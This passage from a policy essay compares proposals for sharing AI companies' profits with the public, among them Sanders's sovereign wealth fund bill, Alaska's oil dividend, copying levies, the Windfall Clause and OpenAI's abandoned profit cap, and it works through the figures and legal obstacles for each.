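The source of the cash is much less clear. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion on half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share. Large American companies have recently paid dividends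 of only about 1% of their share price, and fast-growing ones often pay nothing.

The $7 trillion figure also depends on the bill's broad definition of an AI company. A fund that owns half of each company is worth $7 trillion only if the companies are together worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic might be worth about $1 trillion each, so most of the value would have to come from chip makers, cloud companies and other large technology firms. The table shows what an equal payment would be under different assumptions.

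| Source of the payment | Total per year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a $7 trillion fund | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Company dividends of 1% on the same fund | $70 billion | $205 |
| 5% of a fund owning half of two companies worth $1 trillion each | $50 billion | $146 |
| 5% of a fund owning 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

Selling shares would close the gap for a while. The bill may allow it, since the relevant clause provides only that no payment "shall require" a sale. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders turned into a bill, expect the fund to sell shares regularly. They argue that its stake would be large enough for it to do this without losing influence over the companies. That seems optimistic, because if the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from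 50% to 30% in ten years. The holding would keep its value if share prices rose by about 5% a year, but the fund would have fewer votes.

They also suggest using the shares to support government borrowing. This would raise cash immediately, but taxpayers would owe interest on the dividend they had received.

### Three other plans

Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. A campaign memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes it as an insurance policy that starts to pay "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected industries, and a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without a matching rise in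 jobs.

The money would come from a token tax, from changes that make it cheaper to employ people and harder to write off AI investment, and from warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price. If a share costs $100 today and the government has a warrant to buy it for $300, the warrant pays nothing unless the price passes $300. At $500, the government could buy the share and make $200. Bores chose warrants because they pay off only if the companies do extraordinarily well, and he expects displaced workers to need the money most if that happens.

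This is a sensible kind of insurance, but the trigger could cause as much trouble as a distribution key. Bores gives no figures for any of the three conditions. The share of people in work can fall because the population is ageing, and statisticians cannot easily separate AI's contribution to productivity from that of other factors. Bores wants real-world conditions rather than political discretion to activate the payments, but whoever chose the statistics would still have a lot of discretion.

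Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation (Fortune, 2026), but that pledge does not necessarily cover a dividend.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in growth driven by AI, according to a passage quoted by Roll Call. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point and not a prescription, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

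OpenAI then discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July. The talks were "very preliminary", and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, no other AI company had indicated that it would take part. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values the stake at $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that 14 outside projects would share a total of $1 million in grants and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The projects will report in 2027, and one will compare ways to spread ownership, including public wealth funds.

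In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) instead proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company. He wrote in August that 315 data-centre projects had applied to connect to the electricity grid, and that companies such as Microsoft were being offered connection dates as late as 2033. If an earlier connection lets a company earn £100 million a year for five extra years, the company might willingly give up shares worth part of that £500 million.

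An exchange like this is easier to defend than a tax on half of a company, because the company can refuse. But someone would have to value the public's contribution to each project, much as a collecting society has to value a song. Byrne's main concern is public consent. He cites a poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London in which only 7% of the British public expected society to share the benefits of AI fairly. So far the fund is one MP's proposal, not government policy.

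### Who would get the money, and who would vote?

Supporters of an equal payment disagree about who should receive it. Sanders's office promises it to everyone in America, while OpenAI's paper refers to citizens. The bill itself mentions both "the American people" and every man, woman and child in the United States, but it sets no eligibility rule and does not require equal payments.

If the fund had $350 billion to divide, paying only citizens would raise each payment from about $1,020 to $1,100, since around 7% of residents are not citizens. Paying only adults would raise it to about $1,300. Most people would gain little by excluding others, but those excluded would lose the whole payment. Lawmakers can settle eligibility once for everyone, whereas a distribution key needs new data every year.

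Votes are harder to divide than money. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write the candidate lists for four commissioners, and the speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that controlled both chambers would write every list. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare this design to the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court has weakened similar protections against removal at other agencies in recent years, so the commissioners might be less independent than the bill intends.

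The commissioners would use the fund's votes to put directors on company boards. With exactly half the shares, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests.

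These goals could reduce the dividend, for example if the directors delayed a profitable product because it would put many people out of work. Sanders would probably accept this, since he wants the public to be able to reject harmful uses of AI. His design also partly answers the worry that people who receive a dividend will oppose safety rules, because the commissioners would not have to put returns first. However, voters who received the cheques might still want the commissioners to prioritise returns.

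The bill has several safeguards against capture. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. Every quarter, they would have to publish how they voted, which is more than many collecting societies disclose to their members.

### What happens when share prices fall?

Fortune (2026) asked what would happen if the AI companies turned out to be unprofitable and their shares lost value. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office answered that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it could not lose an investment. But if the shares lost half their value, the 5% payout would also fall by half, and a family of four that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would receive $2,000.

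The bill bases the payout on the average of the fund's monthly values in a single year, so it spreads a fall over that year alone. A five-year average would make the change more gradual. If the fund had supported payments of $1,000 for four years and its shares then permanently lost half their value, the payment would fall to $900 in the first year and reach $500 only in the fifth.

Owning many kinds of company would help more. Norway turns its oil revenue into shares in thousands of companies around the world, so the country depends less on oil (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The Sanders fund would instead keep its shares in the industry that produced the windfall. It could spread its risks only by selling AI shares, which would mean giving up the votes that Sanders wants it to have.

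One reason to accept some of this risk is that, if AI replaces many workers and makes its owners very rich, a fund of AI shares will be worth most when people need it most. This reason doesn't hold if competition keeps profits low, because people could then lose their jobs to AI while the fund had little to pay them.

### The case against a tax in shares

A one-time tax on shares a company has already issued need not reduce investment, because the company cannot undo the investment those shares paid for. This holds only if investors believe the tax will not be repeated. The Sanders bill undermines this argument by also taxing new shares. For every share a company later sold to investors or gave to employees, it would have to give another to the fund.

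Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first tax, half of it owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. It sells $10 billion of new shares and spends the money on a project worth exactly $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors own the $10 billion they paid for, which leaves $45 billion for the original private shareholders, who started with $50 billion. They would break even only if the project were worth $20 billion.

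A company could avoid the tax by borrowing or by using its own profits. Young companies usually have few profits and cannot borrow cheaply, so the rule would hurt them more than Microsoft. Sanders could fix much of the problem by taxing only existing shares and letting later share issues dilute the fund along with other shareholders.

Another objection is that the new shares would dilute the holdings of retirement accounts and public pension funds, as Axios points out. Zuckerman notes that seven large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of America's largest listed companies. If the tax took half of each company's shares, someone with $30,000 in a fund that tracks the index would lose $5,000, and someone with $600,000 would lose $100,000. The first saver would make up the loss in about five years if the annual payment really was $1,000, but in nearly 25 years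 if it was $205. Separating the AI businesses first would reduce both savers' losses, but also the payments.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the burden would fall mainly on shareholders, who have the greatest ability to pay. This is right on average, because wealthy Americans own most of the shares, and most people without savings would gain from an equal payment. But that does not help a retired teacher whose pension fund is short of money, although Congress could compensate pension funds separately.

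Economists have also warned, according to Zuckerman, that a country running a deficit would have to borrow to build up a wealth fund. Norway saves money that its government has not spent, while the United States has no surplus to save. This is a strong objection to buying shares with public money, but a weaker one to a tax paid in shares, which requires no borrowing. Even then, a government that keeps $7 trillion of shares while in debt is in effect investing borrowed money, since it could sell the shares and repay some of the debt. It comes out ahead only if the shares earn more than the interest on that debt.

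The American Action Forum objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the votes that boards or shareholders normally hold before a company issues shares. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property". Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports collecting taxes in something other than cash, but it involved a state tax. The Constitution requires the federal government to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls its tax an excise, and opponents would surely challenge that label in court.

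A fund that owned half of every major AI company might also weaken competition between them. The fund's income would stay the same if one company took $1 billion of profit from another by cutting its prices, and would rise if both kept their prices high. The bill bans the commissioners from using their votes to coordinate rivals, which should prevent open price-fixing. But everyone who received the dividend would still gain a little from high AI prices, though they would also pay those prices as customers.

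Voluntary deals would avoid the fight over property. Donald Trump has shown interest in them, and Altman has offered a 5% stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider such deals a form of corruption, in which companies would trade shares for lighter regulation, and argue that a later administration could undo a private contract. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% offer was more of a "political move" than a shared benefit. But the government has profited from such a stake before. In the year after it took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, the company's shares rose by nearly 400%, during a general boom in chip stocks.

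### When governments paid for copying themselves

Most countries with copying levies make buyers of equipment pay for private copying, but a few governments have paid rightsholders from the general budget. Their experience is relevant to any AI dividend that politicians would have to decide on each year.

Spain abolished its levy at the end of 2011 and began paying rightsholders from the state budget in 2012. They had received roughly €115 million from the levy in its last year, and soon received about €5 million from the budget. Three societies, including EGEDA, which represents film producers, challenged the new scheme in 2013.

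In June 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled for the societies in case C-470/14. Hutty explains their argument in *private copying levies cannot be replaced with funding through general taxation*. EU law lets individuals, but not companies, make private copies, so only individuals should pay the compensation. A payment from general taxes also takes money from companies and from people who never copy anything. The court did not ban state funding, but a government would have to design its taxes so that the cost fell on the people who benefit from the private copying exception. Spain brought back a levy on equipment in 2017.

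Hutty, who worked for an internet exchange and so was not a neutral observer, suggests two more reasons why the societies preferred a levy. Politicians under pressure to save money can cut a payment from the budget, and a levy gives the societies work to do, such as auditing manufacturers and tracking down those who don't pay. Both seem plausible, though Spanish payments fell steeply enough to explain the lawsuit without the second reason.

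In 2015, Finland also replaced its levy with a state payment. Its government halved the annual sum in 2024 to €5.5 million, or about €1 per resident, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report*. CISAC wants Finland to reverse the cut. But copying may do much less harm now than it did in 2015, so a fair review of the evidence could also have led the government to pay less. A payment from the state budget is easy to cut whether or not it is still justified.

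Neither country's experience shows that an AI dividend would shrink as quickly. Rightsholders have far fewer votes than a whole population, and the EU rule about who must pay applies only to compensation for copying.

A levy can fail because of the form of the law that imposes it, as Australia's levy on blank tapes did. Parliament put the levy into a copyright act in 1989, and the money was to go to a collecting society. In 1993 the High Court ruled four to three that the levy was a tax, even though the government would never receive the money. The Australian constitution requires a law that imposes a tax to deal only with taxation, and the copyright act dealt with many other things, so the levy was invalid. Parliament could have passed the levy again in a separate act, but it never did.

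The United States has a similar rule that bills raising revenue must begin in the House of Representatives. Sanders introduced his tax in the Senate, so its sponsors would have to work around the rule. Congress often does this by inserting the Senate's text into a tax bill that the House has already passed, so the obstacle is small.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest record of paying a flat dividend from a public fund. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. Universal Asset Owners put the fund at more than $91.2 billion in May 2026.

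Alaska did not originally plan to pay an equal dividend. A 1980 law would have paid each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. A resident since 1959 would have received $1,050, and a newcomer $50. Two newcomers, Ronald and Patricia Zobel, sued. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982, because a state may not rank its citizens by how long they have lived there. Alaska then paid $1,000 to each eligible resident, including children. A federal AI dividend that favoured long-standing residents would be open to a similar challenge, though it would not necessarily fail for the same reason.

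Equal payment has kept administration cheap. Officials check that applicants lived in Alaska for all of the previous year and intend to stay, decide which absences to excuse, such as those for military service or study, and exclude some people convicted of crimes. The office that does this costs around $10 million a year. That is about $16 for each of the roughly 600,000 people it pays, or under 2% of a $1,000 dividend, whereas administration takes between a tenth and a fifth of Dutch levies. The $10 million does not include the larger cost of managing the investments, which the state would incur even if it paid no dividend.

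Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, but the amount has varied widely. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill list $3,284 for 2022, $1,312 for 2023, $1,702 for 2024 and $1,000 for 2025. The 2025 payment was the same in dollars as the first one, although prices have more than tripled since 1982.

Investment returns caused some of the variation, but political decisions caused the largest cuts. For decades the state followed a formula that gave residents about half of the income available from the fund, averaged over five years. In 2016, when oil prices had collapsed and Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050.

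Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the law already set the dividend, so the governor had nothing to veto. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, and the three men believed the exception also covered the income that pays the dividend. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled that it did not, so legislators must approve the dividend every year like other spending, and the governor may veto it.

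The state has not followed the old formula since. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to restore it and repay what residents had lost, but the 2019 dividend was $1,606, little more than half the amount under the formula. Since 2018 the fund has also paid for a large part of the state's ordinary budget, so a larger dividend means less money for schools and roads, or a new tax. The state currently has no income tax.

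This record makes the American estimate look optimistic. Alaska's fund holds about $123,000 for each resident, while a $7 trillion AI fund would hold about $20,500 for each American. Yet Alaska's 2025 dividend was only $1,000. The state spent about a sixth of the roughly $3.8 billion it withdrew from the fund for that budget year on the dividend. If Congress gave the public the same share of a $350 billion payout, each person would receive about $170.

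Since 2016, Alaska's legislators and governors have kept the dividend below the amount set by the old formula, but they have never abolished it, even in years when the state badly needed money. A payment that reaches nearly everyone seems to survive better than Spain's payment to rightsholders did, although it is no safer from cuts.

### Should the law reserve the money?

Lawmakers could earmark the fund's income for a dividend or put it into the general budget. According to The Fulcrum, nearly all US state-owned sovereign wealth funds support only public education. Norway's fund supports the national budget as a whole and pays no dividend to individuals.

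Earmarking lets people check whether a promise has been kept. A worker who has heard for years that AI will benefit everyone can see whether $1,000 has arrived, but not whether the general budget is slightly larger than it would have been. A visible payment may also persuade voters to accept a tax, or the data centre that Byrne wants to build near them. If the government needs money, it has to take it from people who expect it, which has been politically difficult in Alaska.

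The main argument against an earmarked dividend is that its size has no connection to what people need. If AI shares doubled, the dividend would double too, even if hospitals were closing for lack of money. If the shares collapsed in a recession, the dividend would shrink just when people were losing their jobs. An equal payment also sends most of the money to people who still have work. With $350 billion, Congress could give everyone $1,020, or give 10 million people who had lost their jobs $35,000 each. The second option would help those people far more, but officials would have to decide who had lost work and why.

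Earmarking can also be less effective than it looks. Suppose a state spends $10 billion a year on schools, and a fund gives it another $1 billion that must go to them. If legislators then cut the schools' ordinary budget by $1 billion, the schools gain nothing and the state has $1 billion more for other purposes. A cash dividend is harder to offset in this way because the government has no existing dividend of its own to reduce, though it could cut benefits or raise taxes.

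The stronger argument for earmarking an AI dividend is the poor record of payments that depend on a yearly budget. Spain, Finland and Alaska all cut such payments, Spain and Alaska when public money was short. The law should protect the dividend if the fund is meant to guarantee people a share of AI's gains. If the fund is meant to help people whom AI harms, an ordinary budget can direct the money better, though voters will have to trust politicians to do so.

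The Sanders bill gives the dividend very little protection. It provides that sums are "authorized to be appropriated" from the fund, which only permits Congress to spend the money. No one would be paid unless Congress passed another law, and Congress could choose to fund health care or housing instead. Unlike Alaska, the federal government can commit money permanently, as it does for Social Security pensions. If the bill did this for the dividend, payments would continue unless a later Congress passed a law to stop them.

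## Would AI companies keep a promise to give away windfall profits?

An AI company could promise part of its future profits to the public without waiting for legislation. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which was funded by several sources, including OpenAI, outlines such a promise. A company that signs agrees to donate a rising share of its profits if they ever become large relative to the world economy. Its contract is with a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the benefit of humanity.

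The company would sign long before it earned such profits. A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), proposes that the clause take effect before any single company has "a serious prospect" of a windfall. Signing that early is cheap, because the company will probably never have to pay. In return, the company gains goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about ethics, and perhaps some protection from governments that might otherwise seize a windfall.

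O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the pledge would have an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They assume that the company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount each payment by 10% for every year of waiting and weight the total by the 1% chance that the company owes anything. If the chance were 10% and the payments began in ten years, the same method would give about $170 billion. A board might spend $649 million on goodwill, but it probably wouldn't spend $170 billion.

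### What two companies would owe

The clause measures a company's profit before tax as a share of world output and applies brackets, like an income tax. O’Keefe and colleagues use the brackets below as an illustration. The dollar figures are for a company that earns 2% of world output, if world output is about $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share donated | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
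|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The company donates a little over 10% of its profit and keeps about $2.15 trillion before tax. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company, Saudi Aramco, with enough profit to owe anything. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has probably earned enough since then, but the 1% rate is no higher than what large American companies typically give to charity.

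Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. With no profit, it would owe nothing. That would be true even if all its revenue were profit, because $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, and donations begin at $120 billion.

This is intentional. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for an unlikely future in which one or a few companies earn more than any company in history, and they expect other policies to deal with lesser disruption. Like a fund of AI shares, though, the clause would do little or nothing for people who lost their jobs to AI while profits stayed low. O'Keefe and colleagues mention basing the donation on a company's market value instead, which could require a loss-making company to pay.

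Another gap is that the brackets apply to each company separately. A single company with profits equal to 9% of world output would donate about $1.9 trillion. Ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would earn the same total but donate only $96 billion altogether. The clause therefore guards against one company becoming enormously rich, but it is a poor way to share gains spread across a whole industry.

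### Could directors lawfully sign?

Directors who promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars may seem to betray their shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts let directors give to charity if the gift is reasonable and plausibly helps the company. To judge what is reasonable, courts look at the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. A windfall donation could exceed that limit.

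O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by what it was expected to cost on the day it was signed. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million, and he gained over $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but in 2005 nobody knew what the options would be worth.

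Shareholders would generally have three years from the signing to sue, because Delaware courts treat later payments under a contract as carrying it out, not as new wrongs. A court would also be reluctant to cancel the rights of a distributor that had done nothing improper. The argument seems sound for a remote windfall, though no court has tested it on a promise like this one. It gets weaker as the windfall gets closer, for the same reason the pledge gets more expensive.

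OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom here than most companies because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated social purpose against shareholders' returns. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to exist to benefit humanity. But a general purpose gives no one a right to a particular sum, whereas a windfall clause would specify the amount and give the distributor the right to claim it.

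### Ways out of the promise

A company that signed the clause could try to record its profits in a subsidiary or sister company that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of every company it controls, wherever they arise. This would make the clause harder to avoid than corporate income tax.

The company could also sell its AI business to a company that never signed the clause. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion, of which the clause would take $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that selling it for less than $3 trillion would make shareholders worse off, because the clause also applies to the proceeds. That is true if the buyer has different owners, but if the same shareholders own both companies, they could sell the business to themselves for $1 trillion and keep the other $2 trillion of its value outside the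 clause. No shareholder would object, so the distributor would have to sue.

More simply, a company could avoid paying by keeping its profits low, for example by writing off chips quickly or spending heavily on new data centres. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the accounting rules need more work, since the clause should not punish sensible investment. Key staff could also leave and start a company that had made no such promise.

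If these methods failed, the company could try to renegotiate. By the time it owed large donations, it would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could delay payment in court, lobby for a law that cancelled the contract, or offer the distributor a smaller sum immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving distributors shares in the company, making the company pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. They concede that the clause still depends on the rule of law.

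The companies most likely to earn a windfall may never sign a windfall clause, because they have the most to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company without one might face a harsher tax or nationalization once the public saw how rich it had become. This would persuade only companies that expect governments to act. Investors might also prefer a competitor that hasn't signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies donate non-voting shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits. That would make it easier to raise money but leave less for the public.

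### Would a pledge make the race safer?

Companies that compete to build powerful AI may neglect safety to win. A windfall clause could weaken this incentive, because the winner would keep less of the prize and the losers might value what the winner gave away. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to an earlier mathematical model of such a race.

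In the model, each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, since safety slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster happens, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much companies mind losing to a rival.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's, for an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e) × s. The leader is secure only while overtaking pays no better than losing, which requires

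s ≤ 0.2 / e

If e is 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner must donate half the prize, and every company values donated money at 80% of money it keeps for itself. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 0.9 and losing is worth 0.65, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.72 without losing the race. The clause therefore raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to about 0.47.

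Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from signing the clause under a wide range of assumptions, and more often when the race is more dangerous. A company that discovers it is in the lead may want a weaker clause than the one it signed, but will usually prefer the original to none. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe without the clause, which would only cost it money.

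The result depends on donations much larger than those in the 2020 brackets. A company earning 2% of world output would donate about 10% of its profit, and a donation of that size raises the safety level only from 0.40 to 0.44 in the example above. The companies must also value the donations. Otherwise the clause would have no effect on safety, because it would make winning and losing less attractive in the same proportion.

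Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a company from being the only one to give money away, but a single refusal anywhere in the world would stop the scheme. Once a company has won safely, donating no longer reduces its risk. In the example, it would get 1 by breaking the promise and 0.9 by keeping it. The model gives companies a reason to want a binding promise, but someone still has to enforce it.

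### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

The nearest real case is a promise OpenAI made in 2019, when it was a nonprofit laboratory setting up a company to attract investors. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

OpenAI may have weakened the promise before dropping it. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

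In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap and give the nonprofit shares instead. It argued that the nonprofit's resources would then grow with the company. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman said that demand for AI tools was far higher than the company had expected, and that easier access to capital would help it buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do". When the restructuring was complete, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and would receive more shares if the company's value reached a certain level.

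Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table assumes that the caps would have let investors and staff receive $500 billion in total. This figure is only an illustration, because the real one is not public. The table also leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
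|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If OpenAI is worth less than about $676 billion, the nonprofit does better with shares than it would have under capped returns. Above that value it does worse, and the shortfall is by far the largest in the extreme case that a windfall promise is meant to cover. OpenAI's best defence is that a company with capped returns might never have raised enough money to be worth $5 trillion.

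State officials had a say because the law protects a charity's assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the plans for a year and a half and negotiated with OpenAI. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI prioritises safety. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) reports that a special class of share lets the foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. The foundation could therefore sell shares to pay for grants without giving up control, unlike the fund in the Sanders bill.

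Critics doubt that this control means much. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of the two who don't joined in September 2026, weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California. The critics also object to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders owned shares. Their shares don't prove that the price was too high, but a windfall clause would need rules for such contracts, because an inflated price would move money out of the company before it counted as profit.

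The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of its new wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing, which put its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants that year at about $41 million. The foundation had only about $14 million at the start of the year, so the comparison is slightly unfair. It has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% a year, which would be over $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is a different kind of charity.

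OpenAI abandoned the cap at about the time it began to matter. The foundation's stake implies that the company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. An early investor who bought in when it was worth less than $5 billion would have reached the 100-times limit by then, ignoring dilution from later share sales. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that a pledge becomes harder to accept as the profits get closer.

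The OpenAI case is weaker evidence of how a company would treat a contract with an independent distributor. OpenAI made its promise to the nonprofit that controlled it, so people on the same side could agree to change the promise. An outside distributor could refuse the change or demand more in exchange. The shares and concessions also suggest that a promise is worth more when a public official has the power to defend it.

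### What companies did when they owed a levy

Copying levies give another reason not to rely on goodwill. Phone makers contested Germany's levy for years and made back payments only after a settlement, although the law already required them to pay. Companies might fight much harder over $250 billion than over a few euros per phone.

But the manufacturers were paying for copying that other people did, and they had never agreed to the levy. They also had serious arguments about how much harm the copying caused. A company that signed a windfall clause would have helped to write the terms, taken credit for its generosity and earned the profits itself. Breaking its word would damage its reputation more than disputing a tariff damaged Apple's, so we can't infer from the levy disputes how often signatories would default.

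The deals that two tape-recorder makers struck with GEMA in the 1950s are a closer comparison. The two makers probably agreed to pay because they feared lawsuits, and the industry as a whole paid only once a 1965 law required it. A credible threat of taxation might similarly persuade some AI companies to sign a windfall clause, but the rest would probably pay only if a law made them.

Companies do sometimes keep such promises without being threatened. Before its stock market listing in 2004, Google said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through in 2005. But that promise was small and came due almost immediately. Under a windfall clause, managers who may not have been at the company when it signed would have to give away a much larger share, possibly decades later.

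### Who would receive the money?

The clause commits the money to the benefit of humanity but leaves the decision about how to divide it for later. O'Keefe and colleagues outline three bodies that could distribute it. One is a panel of experts that would make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a fund that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger.

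If the trust paid out the whole $250.8 billion from the earlier example, each of the world's eight billion people would receive about $31 a year. If the money went only to Americans, each would receive about $730. O'Keefe and colleagues see worldwide sharing as an advantage over taxation, because a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. But the company's home government would have a strong incentive to redirect the money, and far more influence over the company than the people in poor countries to whom $31 matters most.

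Grants could do more good than equal payments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite evidence that preventing malaria, for example, helps people more per dollar than giving them cash. But grants also let the managers decide who benefits, which has caused trouble at collecting societies. Among other safeguards, O'Keefe and colleagues would require several managers to approve each grant, recruit them from different countries, and limit how much any one country could receive. They would also give an outside party a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money. This would improve on ordinary charities, which usually only a state attorney general can sue.

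Companies will also want some influence over the spending, and O'Keefe and colleagues would give them some to encourage them to sign. The OpenAI Foundation has chosen disease research and reducing the harms of AI as its priorities. Both are reasonable causes, but most of the directors who oversee that spending also oversee the company, and the public has no vote.

The distributor also has to exist before the windfall, so that someone can monitor the company and enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make small early donations to get it working, but their brackets require nothing until annual profits exceed about $120 billion. If Anthropic had signed, it would not yet have owed its distributor any money for this work.
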